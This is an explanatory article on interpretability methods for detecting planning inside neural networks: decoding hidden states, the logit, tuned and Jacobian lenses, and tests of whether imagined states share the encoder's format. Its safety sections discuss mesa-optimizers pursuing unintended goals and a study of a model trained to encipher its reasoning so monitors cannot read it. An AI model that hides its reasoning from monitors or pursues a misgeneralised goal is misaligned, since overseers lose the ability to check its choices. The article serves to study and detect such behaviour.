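# Detecting internal planning in neural networks by decoding their hidden layers

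## Internal planning and the idea of decoding it

A neural network plans internally when it works out possible courses of action before giving an answer. Engineers can also write a planning program around a network, as the makers of several chess engines have done. It is harder to say whether a network can learn to plan during training without that ability being built in, and how an outsider could tell. One proposal from 2024 is to decode the numbers a network computes partway through its work into pictures of the situations it may be evaluating.

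Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine built around a neural network. In ordinary play, a search program tries out moves, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, spends more effort on the promising ones, and plays the move it has explored most. The program can print the boards it considered. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used the network without the search program. They gave it one board at a time and took the move it ranked highest after a single forward pass, which is one run of the calculation from input to output. Used this way, the network still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

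Without the search program, there is no record of a search to print. The network may have worked through some of the boards that would follow its move, or it may have recognised a good move from the look of the position, as a strong player does in a fast game. Its training leaves both possibilities open. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how the part of Leela that chooses moves learns to match the share of visits that the search program gave to each move in earlier games. The network could learn to reproduce these search results by running a compressed search in its layers, or by storing so many chess patterns that it can usually guess the result of a search.

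### From board to move

A board enters the network as twelve 8-by-8 grids of ones and zeros, one for each kind of piece on each side, plus a few more grids for information such as castling rights. The encoder, the first part of the network, turns these into a vector of 768 numbers for each square. (Writers on this type of network often call its whole body an encoder, but in decoding it means only this first conversion.) Fifteen layers then revise the vectors in turn. The numbers that the network holds at any stage in between are a hidden state. In Leela, a hidden state has 64 times 768 numbers, or about 49,000. Recurrent networks run the same layers several times, and the numbers that pass from one step to the next are also hidden states.

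The network ends in two output heads, which turn the final hidden state into an answer. The policy head scores every pair of squares (one to move from and one to move to), discards the illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. The value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

Neither head outputs a board, so a researcher has to train another network, called a state decoder, to reconstruct the input position from the encoder's output. The researcher already has that position, so the decoder is mainly of interest for what it produces when given a hidden state from layer 8 or layer 12. In chess the output head and state decoder are separate, but in some networks the answer is itself a state of the environment, so one component can serve as both.

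### What counts as planning

In reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and reward, researchers have mostly used the word "planning" for systems with an explicit model of their environment. MuZero, for example, learns such a model and uses it to run a tree search designed by its developers. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that has no such model and plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Under the usual definition, this agent could not count as planning, so they set three conditions instead. The agent must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions. It must evaluate these plans by predicting their consequences, though the conditions don't specify how. And the plans must influence what it does.

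This is close to older usage. In classical AI, planning is a search for a series of actions that leads from the present state to a goal, and Bush and colleagues cite a neuroscience definition in which planning means selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are. Their conditions concern the moment of decision, so they exclude using a model during training to improve the agent's general habits, which is also called planning in reinforcement learning.

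In one of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues use, White's only winning move is knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and then White's rook goes to h4 and gives checkmate. A network that plans here has to represent something like this sequence, predict that it ends in mate, and give up the knight because of that prediction. Any of these can be missing. For instance, a hidden state may contain information about the rook move that has no effect on the choice of the knight move. A researcher who only reads hidden states cannot tell whether the information has an effect. Finding out requires changing the hidden state and checking whether the behaviour changes with it, as Bush and colleagues did with their agent.

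Look-ahead is a weaker condition than planning. A network looks ahead if it uses information about future moves to choose the present one, even if it follows only one line of play and never compares it with another. Jenner and colleagues report look-ahead in Leela for positions like the knight sacrifice, but acknowledge that they did not test whether it compares several lines. Cruz (2025) has since given evidence in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that Leela considers more than one line, so the difference between look-ahead and planning may turn out to be small for this network.

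Finding future states inside a network does not show that it plans, because a network can simulate the future without choosing anything. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to fixed rules. *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination* (Wichers, Tao et al., 2024) describes a network that receives the first grid and has to produce the fourth. The network may well compute the second and third grids on the way. If so, its hidden states represent future states of its environment, but it has no decision to make.

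A network can choose moves using learned rules of thumb, without considering future moves. For example, a knight move that attacks two pieces at once (a fork) is often good, and Jenner and colleagues point out that a network could learn to play forks purely from what they look like on the board. A network with enough such rules might play very good chess. The same network can also use rules of thumb in some positions and look-ahead in others. Jenner and colleagues claim look-ahead only for certain complicated positions, and note that even human players judge many positions without it.

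Watching a network play is not enough to tell whether it is planning or following heuristics. Sokoban agents of the kind that Bush and colleagues studied perform better with extra computation, as one would expect of a planner, but some other mechanism could produce the same improvement. The difference matters most in unfamiliar situations. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) argue that how a network generalizes to new situations depends on whether it selects actions by heuristics or by planning. For example, a chess network that plays a fork whenever it sees one will do so even in the rare position where the fork allows the opponent to mate in one, a mistake that a network that plans might avoid.

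### Mesa-optimization

The proposal to decode hidden states grew out of a worry in AI safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Training is an optimizer because it searches through settings of a network's parameters. The trained network need not be one, just as a bottle cap that somebody optimized to keep water in a bottle does not search for anything. But training could produce a network that runs its own search, which is called mesa-optimization. Their first example is a network that predicts the outcomes of possible plans and looks for those with a desired result. Engineers had already built something like this by hand in TreeQN, an agent that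 runs a tree search over its own internal encoding of states, and a network could conceivably learn a similar procedure.

Programmers specify the base objective, which is what training rewards, but nobody writes the mesa-objective, which guides such a search within the network. The mesa-objective is whatever happened to do well under the training reward. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze, where all the doors in training are red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will score the same in every training maze. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the second agent will navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

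*Visualizing neural network planning* (Wichers, Tao and colleagues, 2024) treats internal planning as one form of mesa-optimization, in which a network searches through possible future states and selects the ones that best satisfy an internal goal. It is important that such a network's goal agrees with human values, and people might be able to infer the goal from the states the network searches through.

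If every door in the maze is red, the states that the agent favours show it at a red door, whether its goal is to reach red objects or doors. Distinguishing these goals requires a maze where the doors aren't red and some other object is, and there one can simply watch where the agent goes. Decoding could add the states that the agent considered and rejected, which never appear in its behaviour. If the decoded states include arriving at the blue door, and the agent then walks to a red vase, its choice would be hard to explain as a failure to find the door.

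A network could also meet the three conditions for planning without having a goal that one could read off, because only the definition of an optimizer requires an explicitly represented objective. Hubinger and colleagues only assume that a network that searches will have a coherent objective, and they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. The problem remains in later work. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, presents a Sokoban network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer. They report that they can identify its plans and its model of how plans unfold, but they are more guarded about the part that chooses between plans, which they describe as "sort of a value function".

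### The proposal and its sources

A network that plans may store the states it is considering in the same format as its encoder's output. If it does, a decoder trained to rebuild the present state from that output should also turn later hidden states into pictures of the states under consideration.

Nevan Wichers, Victor Tao, Riccardo Volpato and Fazl Barez made this proposal in two texts of May 2024. They published the post *Visualizing neural network planning* on 9 May on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, and presented the paper *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination* at a workshop at that year's ICML, a machine-learning conference. The post is about mesa-optimization, a term that the paper doesn't use. The paper's motive is more everyday. An agent that has to turn left or right in a maze may predict the state that would follow a left turn, and a person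 who could see this prediction could check whether the decision is safe and rests on the right reasons. The logit lens had already applied a late part of a network to its earlier layers in language models in 2020, though not to picture states of an environment.

If a decoder applied to layer 10 of a chess network produced a board that could arise three moves later, this would be good evidence that the network represents a possible future, and some evidence that it predicts the consequences of its moves. It would not show that the choice of move depends on that board. A failure to decode such a board would be even harder to interpret, because Bush and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of actions, and a network could represent the moves without representing the boards in between. Wichers and colleagues recovered recognisable intermediate grids from small Game of Life networks, but the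 method did not work on a larger chess network.

Nobody appears to have published a replication or an extension of the method since. The closest work in chess is by Sandmann and colleagues, who applied Leela's own policy head to its middle layers. This gives the preferred moves at each layer, but not board positions. For language-model agents, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a decoder that extracts a whole plan from the hidden states at once. However, it decodes actions rather than states, and its designers had a target plan for each episode to check it against. Wichers and colleagues had no such targets to train a decoder on, because they had no record of which states, if any, the chess network was considering.

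## How the logit lens reads the intermediate layers of a language model

The logit lens applies a language model's own output head to a hidden state from an earlier layer, giving the words the model would predict if its calculation stopped there. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post about GPT-2. The logit lens requires no training or labelled examples, only access to the model's weights and hidden states.

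### From a token to a prediction

GPT-2 splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. At each position, it predicts the next token by assigning a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The largest version does this in five steps.

1. The model looks up the current token in a matrix W, which has one row of 1,600 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. That row, plus some numbers that mark the position in the text, is the starting vector.
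2. Forty-eight layers revise the vector in turn. Each layer calculates a change, using the vectors at earlier positions as well, and adds it to the vector.
3. A final normalization rescales the vector so that its numbers have a standard average and spread.
4. The model multiplies the result by the transpose of W. This gives each token a score, called a logit, which is larger the more closely the vector lines up with that token's row in W.
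5. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total.

The last three steps are the output head. To use the logit lens at layer ℓ, a researcher takes the vector $h_\ell$ that comes out of that layer and goes straight to step 3:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\,W^{\top}\right)$$

Some newer models have a separate output matrix instead of reusing W, and for those models the lens uses that matrix. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual output, so comparing the two is an easy way to check the code. Each layer only adds to the vector, so the final vector equals $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add. At any earlier layer, the logit lens sets the sum of those later additions to zero.

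A toy model with two layers and no normalization illustrates the arithmetic. Its vocabulary is "the", "cat" and "dog", and its vectors have two numbers. The rows of W are (2, 0) for "the", (0, 2) for "cat" and (−1, 1) for "dog". The input is "the", so the vector starts at (2, 0). Layer 1 adds (−2.5, 0.5) and layer 2 adds (0.5, 0.5).

| Stage | Vector | Logits: the, cat, dog | Probabilities: the, cat, dog |
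|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (2, 0) | 4, 0, −2 | 98%, 2%, 0% |
| After layer 1 | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1, 1, 1 | 6%, 47%, 47% |
| After layer 2 | (0, 1) | 0, 2, 1 | 9%, 67%, 24% |

Normal use shows only the bottom row. The logit lens adds the row above it, where the toy model already favours an animal but scores the two animals equally.

### What the layers of GPT-2 look like

In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found much the same progression on a larger scale. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, later layers gave words of the right part of speech or register, and layers after that gave better guesses, though some of these phases were sometimes missing. In one test on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, an early guess after "an aut" was "oreceptor", which later layers changed to the correct "oregressive". After "175", the lens showed "million" in some layers, but the model ended up predicting a comma (the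 abstract has "billion"). By the middle layers, the model's final prediction was usually among the top candidates, even if their order was still wrong.

The convergence was not always gradual. In one example, the text explained what people sometimes mean by "plasma", and the next sentence got as far as "other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted that "plasma" would follow, but the lens ranked the word low until the very last layers. The model must have kept some record of the word to copy it, but in a form that the lens did not show. So a word that is missing from the lens's output at layer 30 may still be present in the hidden state.

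The hidden states also almost never looked like the input. In the toy model, "the" falls from 98% to 6% after one layer, and something similar happened in GPT-2. nostalgebraist measured this using the KL divergence, which is how poorly one probability distribution stands in for another. After one layer, the distribution was already closer to the final output, 47 layers later, than to the input token. This was surprising because one might expect a gradual change from resembling the input to resembling the output. nostalgebraist tentatively suggested that GPT-2 immediately converts its input into a rough prediction and uses the remaining layers to refine it.

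According to an addendum to the post, the picture of a sudden jump followed by a smooth approach was misleading. A reader called Gurkenglas pointed out that KL divergence is not a distance, because its value depends on which distribution one starts from and the steps along a path do not add up the way distances do. Gurkenglas and another reader, algon33, suggested measuring how far each layer was from the input instead. This measurement still showed a fast change after the first layer, but a much smaller one. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of about 50,000.

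How well the model preserved an input token depended on its context. Three commas in the same passage were preserved to very different degrees. The first "plasma" was preserved very well, which may be how the later layers were able to copy it. But "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract were not preserved well, although nothing earlier in the passage could have supplied them, so the model does not simply preserve rare words. This evidence suggests that the input soon stops being the top guess, but much information about it can remain. This is relevant to the proposal to decode hidden states in the format of the encoder's output, because in GPT-2 the encoder and the output head share the matrix W.

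### Why the method works, and a model on which it would not

Nothing in a language model's training requires its middle layers to make sense when multiplied by the transpose of W. To show this, nostalgebraist imagines a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector it receives. A rotation loses no information, so the layers could take it into account and the output would be identical, but the logit lens would give nonsense.

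Suppose that layer 1 of the toy model rotated its result by a half turn, which flips the signs, and layer 2 began by flipping them back. The final answer would still be "cat" at 67%. After layer 1, however, the vector would be (0.5, −0.5), and the lens would show "the" at 79% and "cat" and "dog" at about 11% each. Someone reading this would think that layer 1 had done little to the input, even though the model had made as much progress towards its answer as before.

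GPT-2 probably avoids changing format between layers because of two features of the design and training of such models. One is the residual connection, in which a layer adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. A layer that adds nothing leaves the format as it was, while a layer that reverses the vector has to learn to add exactly minus two times the vector. The other is weight decay, a penalty during training that grows with the square of the network's weights. A single weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, but two weights of ½ add only ½ in total. This encourages the network to spread a change over many layers in small steps. Together, these features would tend to keep one format throughout the network and make the guesses change smoothly. As nostalgebraist acknowledges, they don't explain why the input fades so abruptly.

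These are tendencies. A network could still change format if that improved its predictions, and this seems to happen to some extent in practice. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) attributes the weakness of the logit lens in early layers to representations that have not yet been "rotated into output coordinates". Real networks seem to fall between GPT-2's fairly stable format and the imagined model that rotates everything.

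### BLOOM, GPT-Neo and the tuned lens

Other language models were harder to read than GPT-2. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that the method extracted little of use from the GPT-Neo family, and that keeping the last layer in place between the hidden state and the output head helped only partly. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found that even with this change, the lens gave no interpretable predictions for one passage before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The lens also did badly on BLOOM and the small model OPT 125M. In both, the top guess in more than half the layers was often the input token itself, unlike in GPT-2.

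The logit lens's guesses can be systematically off even when they look sensible. Averaged over a large amount of text, a good reading of a layer should give each token about as much probability as the model's output does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's averages differed from the output's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models that Belrose and colleagues compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differ by only 0.0068 bits. It is therefore risky to interpret changes in the guesses from layer to layer as the model revising its prediction in response to evidence. If a layer always gives commas too much probability, the fall in that probability at later layers is not a response to the sentence.

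Belrose and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the later layers may add roughly the same vector to every input, and the output head may depend on this vector, which the logit lens replaces with zero. Second, the representation of a feature may change from layer to layer. In Pythia 12B, they found that the statistics of hidden states differed more between layers that were further apart, and that the last layer often differed sharply from the ones before it.

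Their remedy, the tuned lens, trains a small translator for each layer. The translator is a matrix $A_\ell$, which can undo a rotation or other change of format, and a vector $b_\ell$, which can supply the missing constant:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell A_\ell + b_\ell)\,W^{\top}\right)$$

In the toy model with the half turn, a translator that multiplied by −1 would restore the original reading.

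Each translator initially leaves its input unchanged. Training then adjusts the translator, but not the model, to bring its prediction as close as possible to the model's own final output. If the target were instead the true next word of the text, a translator could learn patterns of language that the model had not learned, and its predictions would then reflect information that is not in the model. Training a full set takes under an hour on one machine with eight graphics processors. Their predictions were closer to the final output than those of the logit lens in every model family tested, and less biased.

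The tuned lens could use information in the hidden state that the model ignores. To check, Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the hidden state that mattered most to the lens. They erased those directions from the hidden state of Pythia 410M at layer 18 and ran the remaining layers. Directions with more influence on the lens also tended to have more influence on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This is evidence that the lens and the model use much of the same information, but it does not show that any particular word the lens decodes at layer 18 helps to produce the answer.

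### Reading an encoder with the model's own decoder

The logit lens relies on an unbroken chain of additions from the layer being read to the output. Translation and speech-recognition models often lack this chain because they have two stacks of layers. The first stack, the encoder, turns the input into vectors, and the second, the decoder, uses those vectors to generate the output. No residual connection links the two stacks, so there is no obvious way to apply the output matrix to the encoder's layers.

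*DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) uses the entire decoder instead. The decoder normally receives the output of the encoder's last layer. DecoderLens gives it the output of an earlier layer and has it generate text as usual, again without any training. This produces a piece of text for each encoder layer instead of a ranking of single tokens.

Langedijk and colleagues asked Flan-T5, a question-answering model, for the capitals of all 193 members of the United Nations. For Colombia, layers 3 and 8 of one version gave back the question. Layer 12 gave a correct sentence about Bogotá, layer 16 gave a remark about how friendly Colombians are, and layer 19 gave Buenos Aires. The final layer, 24, gave "bogota". In all three sizes of the model, some intermediate layer got more answers right than the final layer when the prompts were capitalized normally. With lower-case prompts,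 the final layer was always best. The researchers suspect that this is because the model more often splits lower-case country names into several tokens and has to put them together first.

A decoder this capable can also produce well-formed output when the hidden state contains no answer, so researchers have to compare the output's accuracy with chance. The same researchers trained a small model to find truth values that satisfy a logical formula, such as *a* true and *b* false. Nearly all the wrong outputs from early layers still had the correct form. Even when they gave the decoder random noise, it listed variables and truth values in the right order. Chance in this task was about 29%, the average share of well-formed outputs that are correct, and outputs from the first two layers were no more accurate than that.

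*Lenses* (Goswami and Bompilwar, 2024) describes Diffusion Lens, a method by Toker and colleagues that applies the same idea to image generation. It takes the outputs of a text encoder's intermediate layers and passes them to the image generator, which normally receives the encoder's final output. The resulting images show common animals such as kangaroos at early layers, while a dik-dik, a small antelope, appears only at later ones.

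### Use and standing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the logit lens widely, often in its original form. One of the more demanding tests involves models whose reasoning people cannot read. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this text, but training might lead models to write it in a private code. Fang and Marks (2025) deliberately created such a case in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet, so that "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". The model still answered in English, and it correctly answered 72% of 50 questions that need intermediate steps. One of these questions describes the astronaut Sally Ride without naming her and asks for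 the capital of her birth state.

When researchers applied the logit lens to the hidden states of a model writing in cipher, the top token at intermediate-to-late layers was often the English word that the model was about to encipher. Accuracy was highest around layer 58. The researchers then built a transcript from that layer's tokens, keeping only those with a high enough logit, and had a small language model turn it into prose. This procedure did not use the cipher. One raw transcript includes "now question asking for capital city state capital York Albany correct?", which follows the actual reasoning quite closely. A larger model compared the finished prose with the true reasoning and rated them substantially similar.

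So the hidden states kept an English format even though the written reasoning contained no English. Fang and Marks caution that their training made only small changes to a model that already reasoned in English, and may have left its middle layers largely unchanged. A code that arose by itself during reinforcement learning might not correspond to English words at all, and the lens could then fail as it does in the rotation example.

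Most uses of the logit lens are more modest. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) follows the probability of a target word through 28 layers to see why telling the model not to use the word can backfire. For the first 22 layers, the probability is close to zero whether or not the instruction works. It then peaks around layer 25 and falls if the instruction works, but keeps rising if it fails. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the lens to help label a direction inside a model that affects how often the model catches errors. Words such as "Nope" and "Wait" rank highly for that direction.

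Checks of the logit lens's reliability are mixed but fairly encouraging. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares it with Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a new prompt and has a model put it into words. At middle depth, the two methods agreed on whether a hidden state already held the answer in about 76% of reasoning steps. In nearly all the others, the logit lens missed an answer that Patchscopes found. The choice between the logit lens and the tuned lens may not always matter much. In a single exploratory run, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found no sign that switching to the tuned lens changed its results much.

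Researchers who use the logit lens have also become more careful about what they conclude from it. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) applies the lens only to the last ten layers, because the model is never trained to decode earlier hidden states with its output head. It treats the results as a sign that information can be decoded from those layers, not as direct evidence that the model uses it. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear among the top-ranked tokens.

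In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues proposed a replacement for the logit lens, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measure how a very small change to a hidden state alters the model's final vectors at the same position and later ones, and average this effect over a thousand prompts. This gives a matrix for each layer, which multiplies the hidden state before it goes to the output head. If the matrix is the identity, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. The two mostly agree in the last several layers, but in earlier layers the J-lens finds readable content where the logit lens does not. Gurnee and colleagues still call the logit lens "quite useful in practice".

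The tuned lens predicts the model's output better than the logit lens does, but it can hide the intermediate steps that matter most to anyone looking for signs of planning. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country that makes champagne, and its hidden state at some layer represents France. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it scores better for showing "Paris" than "France". Gurnee and colleagues report that it does tend to "skip ahead" to the answer in this way on problems with unspoken intermediate steps.

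It is less clear how much of the J-lens's advantage comes from correcting the format. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, reports that the core claims replicated on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. But the reviewer notes that a J-lens restricted to effects at a single position does only slightly better than the logit lens on the quantitative tests. Most of the measured gain comes from including words the model might say later.

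On GPT-2, the logit lens may work better than the newer J-lens. A self-described beginner reports in *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* that the logit lens recovered the model's next word better at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. These results are weak evidence about larger models, because the J-lens used at most 150 text sequences instead of about a thousand, and GPT-2 is unusually easy to read with the logit lens. Early layers remain difficult for every version of the lens. Gurnee and colleagues find the J-lens mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of a model. On a task about uncertainty, *U-Space* (2026) found no improvement there from a variant designed to read earlier layers more cleanly.

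## The hypothesis that imagined states share the encoder's format

Wichers and colleagues propose a state decoder that learns to invert the encoder. It can therefore recover an imagined position from a hidden state only if the network stores that position in much the same format as a real one.

### Three claims and how to test them

Let $s$ be the current state of the environment and $E$ the encoder. The network computes

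$$h_0 = E(s), \qquad h_\ell = f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) \quad \text{for } \ell = 1, \dots, L,$$

where $f_\ell$ is layer $\ell$. The output head turns $h_L$ into the answer. The state decoder $D$ learns from many examples to make $D(E(s))$ close to $s$, and the method consists of computing $D(h_\ell)$ at a middle layer and looking at the result. $D$ will produce some output for any vector of the right size, but its training covers only vectors that come from the encoder.

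Suppose that $D(h_8)$ looks like a position $s'$ from three moves ahead. Interpreting this as evidence of planning involves three claims: that the hidden states represent candidate states such as $s'$, that some $h_\ell$ is close to $E(s')$, and that the network chooses its move by comparing such states. The second claim is the same-format hypothesis. Either of the other two can be true even if this hypothesis is false, so each claim needs its own test.

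If the network represents $s'$, then $h_\ell$ contains enough information, in some form, to work out $s'$. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states with known labels. A probe can adapt to an unfamiliar format, but researchers have to supply the labels, for example by taking the best line of play from a chess engine and guessing that the network considered it too. The probe also has to be simple, because the hidden state contains the current position, and a powerful enough probe could work out the best line from that position even if the network had not.

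The same-format hypothesis also predicts that $D$ should decode $h_\ell$ into $s'$ without further training, and that $h_\ell$ should be nearer to $E(s')$ than to the encoding of the current state. Decoding with $D$ is attractive because researchers don't have to guess $s'$ in advance. In a looser version of the hypothesis, $h_\ell$ is $E(s')$ plus other information. $D$ would then have to ignore the other information, which it was not trained to do.

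If the network chooses by comparing candidate states, changing one of them inside the network should change the choice. Decoding alone cannot test this. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) describes a case where readable information made almost no difference to the answer. The model was a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned with Coconut, a method that trains a language model to feed its last hidden state back in as its next input instead of writing out a reasoning step. It solved puzzles such as whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple, given a list of which made-up categories belong to which. The logit lens showed the right answer in these unwritten steps from the beginning. But when the researchers removed the steps, accuracy stayed at 99.0%, because the model had already worked out the answer from the question and was only carrying it through the steps.

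### Writing a state into the network

In the most direct test of the same-format hypothesis, a researcher chooses a state $s'$, computes $E(s')$, puts it into a hidden layer and runs the rest of the network. If later layers use the encoder's format, the output should change in a way the researcher can predict from $s'$.

The hypothesis makes an exact prediction for a Game of Life network. Suppose the network runs three steps, each computing one generation, and a researcher replaces the hidden state after the first step with the encoding of an unrelated grid. The remaining two steps should then produce the grid that follows two generations after the unrelated one. A correct result would be strong evidence, because a network would almost never get a whole grid right by chance. Wichers and colleagues report only decoding, so it is unknown whether their networks would produce the correct grid.

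Chess is harder because the hidden state also has to hold the current position. Replacing all of $h_5$ with $E(s')$ would give the remaining ten layers a different board. At best, the network would then output a good move for that board, which would show that these layers can decode the encoder's format but not that they use it for imagined positions. A better test would add a multiple of $E(s') - E(s)$ to the hidden state instead of replacing it. In the puzzle where White gives up a knight on g6 to mate with the rook on h4, $s'$ could be an altered version of the final position in which the black king has a way out. Adding this change should make the knight move less likely. To check that the effect isn't just the result of damaging the network, the researcher could compare it with adding the change for the true final position and an equally large change that encodes an irrelevant board.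 Neither should make the knight move less likely.

If adding $E(s')$ to a layer doesn't have the predicted effect, the layer could be the wrong one, the added vector could be too weak, or the network might not represent future positions at all. A successful test wouldn't be enough to confirm the hypothesis, because later layers might be able to use $E(s')$ even if the earlier ones never produce anything like it. Decoding is also needed to test whether they do.

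Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) ran the closest thing to this test in language models in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. They skipped layers of Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, so that layer 6, for example, received the output of layer 4 instead of the layer 5 output it was trained on. The model still performed fairly well when they skipped middle layers, but skipping one of the first few layers was catastrophic. Skipping early layers gives a later layer something close to the encoder's output, so this suggests that the middle layers share a format with each other but not with the encoder.

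Skipping an early layer might also be harmful because the layer does indispensable work, whatever the format. But Sun and colleagues also measured how similar the hidden states were from layer to layer, and the results again suggested a stable format in the middle of the network. In the 40-layer Llama2-13B, the middle layers formed one large group, while the first few layers and the last one or two were separate. The same-format hypothesis further requires that this stable format be the encoder's.

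### Reasons to expect a shared format

The best reason applies to recurrent networks, which use the same weights at every step. Call one step $F$. At the first step $F$ has to read the encoder's output, and at the second step it has to read its own. If $F$ has learned to turn one Game of Life grid into the next when the grid is in the encoder's format, the simplest solution is for its output to be in that format too:

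$$F(E(s)) \approx E(\text{next}(s)).$$

If imagined states share the encoder's format, $F$ can use a single set of rules at every step. Otherwise it would have to learn to handle two formats. A chess network whose fifteen layers have different weights has no such reason to keep one format, since layer 7 only ever receives the output of layer 6.

Residual connections, which probably help to keep one format throughout GPT-2, are a reason that does apply to such a network. They make a middle hidden state the sum of the encoder's output and a series of changes:

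$$h_\ell = E(s) + \text{change}_1 + \dots + \text{change}_\ell.$$

The results from Llama 2 suggest that this keeps the format stable over most of the network, but that the first few layers may still change it a good deal.

A third reason to expect a shared format is that the network could then evaluate imagined positions with the same parts it uses for real ones. This is persuasive for recurrent networks, but less so for a network that runs each layer only once. By the time layer 8 has produced a future position, the layers that analysed the current position in the encoder's format have already run. Layers 9 to 15 could evaluate the future position, but they would need it in the format they normally read, which may not be the encoder's.

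MuZero is a good test of these arguments because its developers built it to plan with imagined states. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three parts. A representation function, which is the encoder, turns the observation into a hidden state. A dynamics function computes the next hidden state from a hidden state and a possible action. A prediction function estimates a hidden state's value and suggests moves. The search applies the dynamics function repeatedly and uses the same prediction function to evaluate both real and imagined states. So MuZero has both repeated weights and reuse, and it certainly compares candidate states.

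Training does not require imagined states to share the encoder's format. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero only to predict rewards, values and moves. They point out that its hidden states need not correspond to the true state of the environment or contain enough information to reconstruct the observation.

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, looked at what happens in practice. They trained MuZero on MountainCar, a simple task with a car that has to get up a hill, and gave it a hidden state of only four numbers. They then followed one successful run in two ways. In one, they encoded every observation from the run. In the other, they encoded only the first observation and had the dynamics function imagine the rest, given the actions that the agent really took. Under the same-format hypothesis, the two paths through the space of hidden states should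 roughly coincide. Instead, the imagined states occupied a completely different region from the encoded ones, and this happened repeatedly across experiments.

This is the most direct evidence against the hypothesis, and it comes from a system that certainly plans. De Vries and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the lack of a training penalty to keep the two paths together. The prediction function can apparently learn to use states from both regions. But the evidence is limited, since the task is tiny and the researchers judged the mismatch from a three-dimensional projection. They did not test whether a state decoder trained on the encoded states would work on the imagined ones, as it could have to some extent despite the distance.

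A larger experiment shows that whole imagined boards can be decoded when training encourages it. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained MuZero together with a decoder that had to reconstruct the real observation from both encoded states and imagined states up to five steps ahead. In Gomoku and 9x9 Go, the decoded boards were accurate a few imagined steps ahead but blurry by step 20. Decoded Atari screens were less accurate, especially for small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout.

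This decoder was trained on imagined states, so it could have learned to read two formats, and its success does not support the same-format hypothesis. In Go, the version with the decoder was rated 89 points above an otherwise identical version without one. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that MuZero's performance changed little when a reconstruction penalty was added. These results suggest that a network could keep full boards decodable from its imagined states without playing worse, but ordinary training may not lead it to do so.

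### A four-cell corridor

A small example shows what decoding would look like if the hypothesis were true, and how it can go wrong. An agent stands in cell 1 of a four-cell corridor. The encoder represents each cell as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so cell 1 is $e_1 = (1, 0, 0, 0)$, cell 2 is $e_2 = (0, 1, 0, 0)$, and so on. The state decoder shows the four numbers unchanged. A number near 1 means the agent is in that cell, and a number near 0 means the cell is empty.

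| What the network is considering | Hidden state | What the decoder shows |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 3, in the encoder's format | (0, 0, 1, 0) | Agent in cell 3 |
| Cell 3, with entries 1 and 3 swapped | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Agent in cell 1 |
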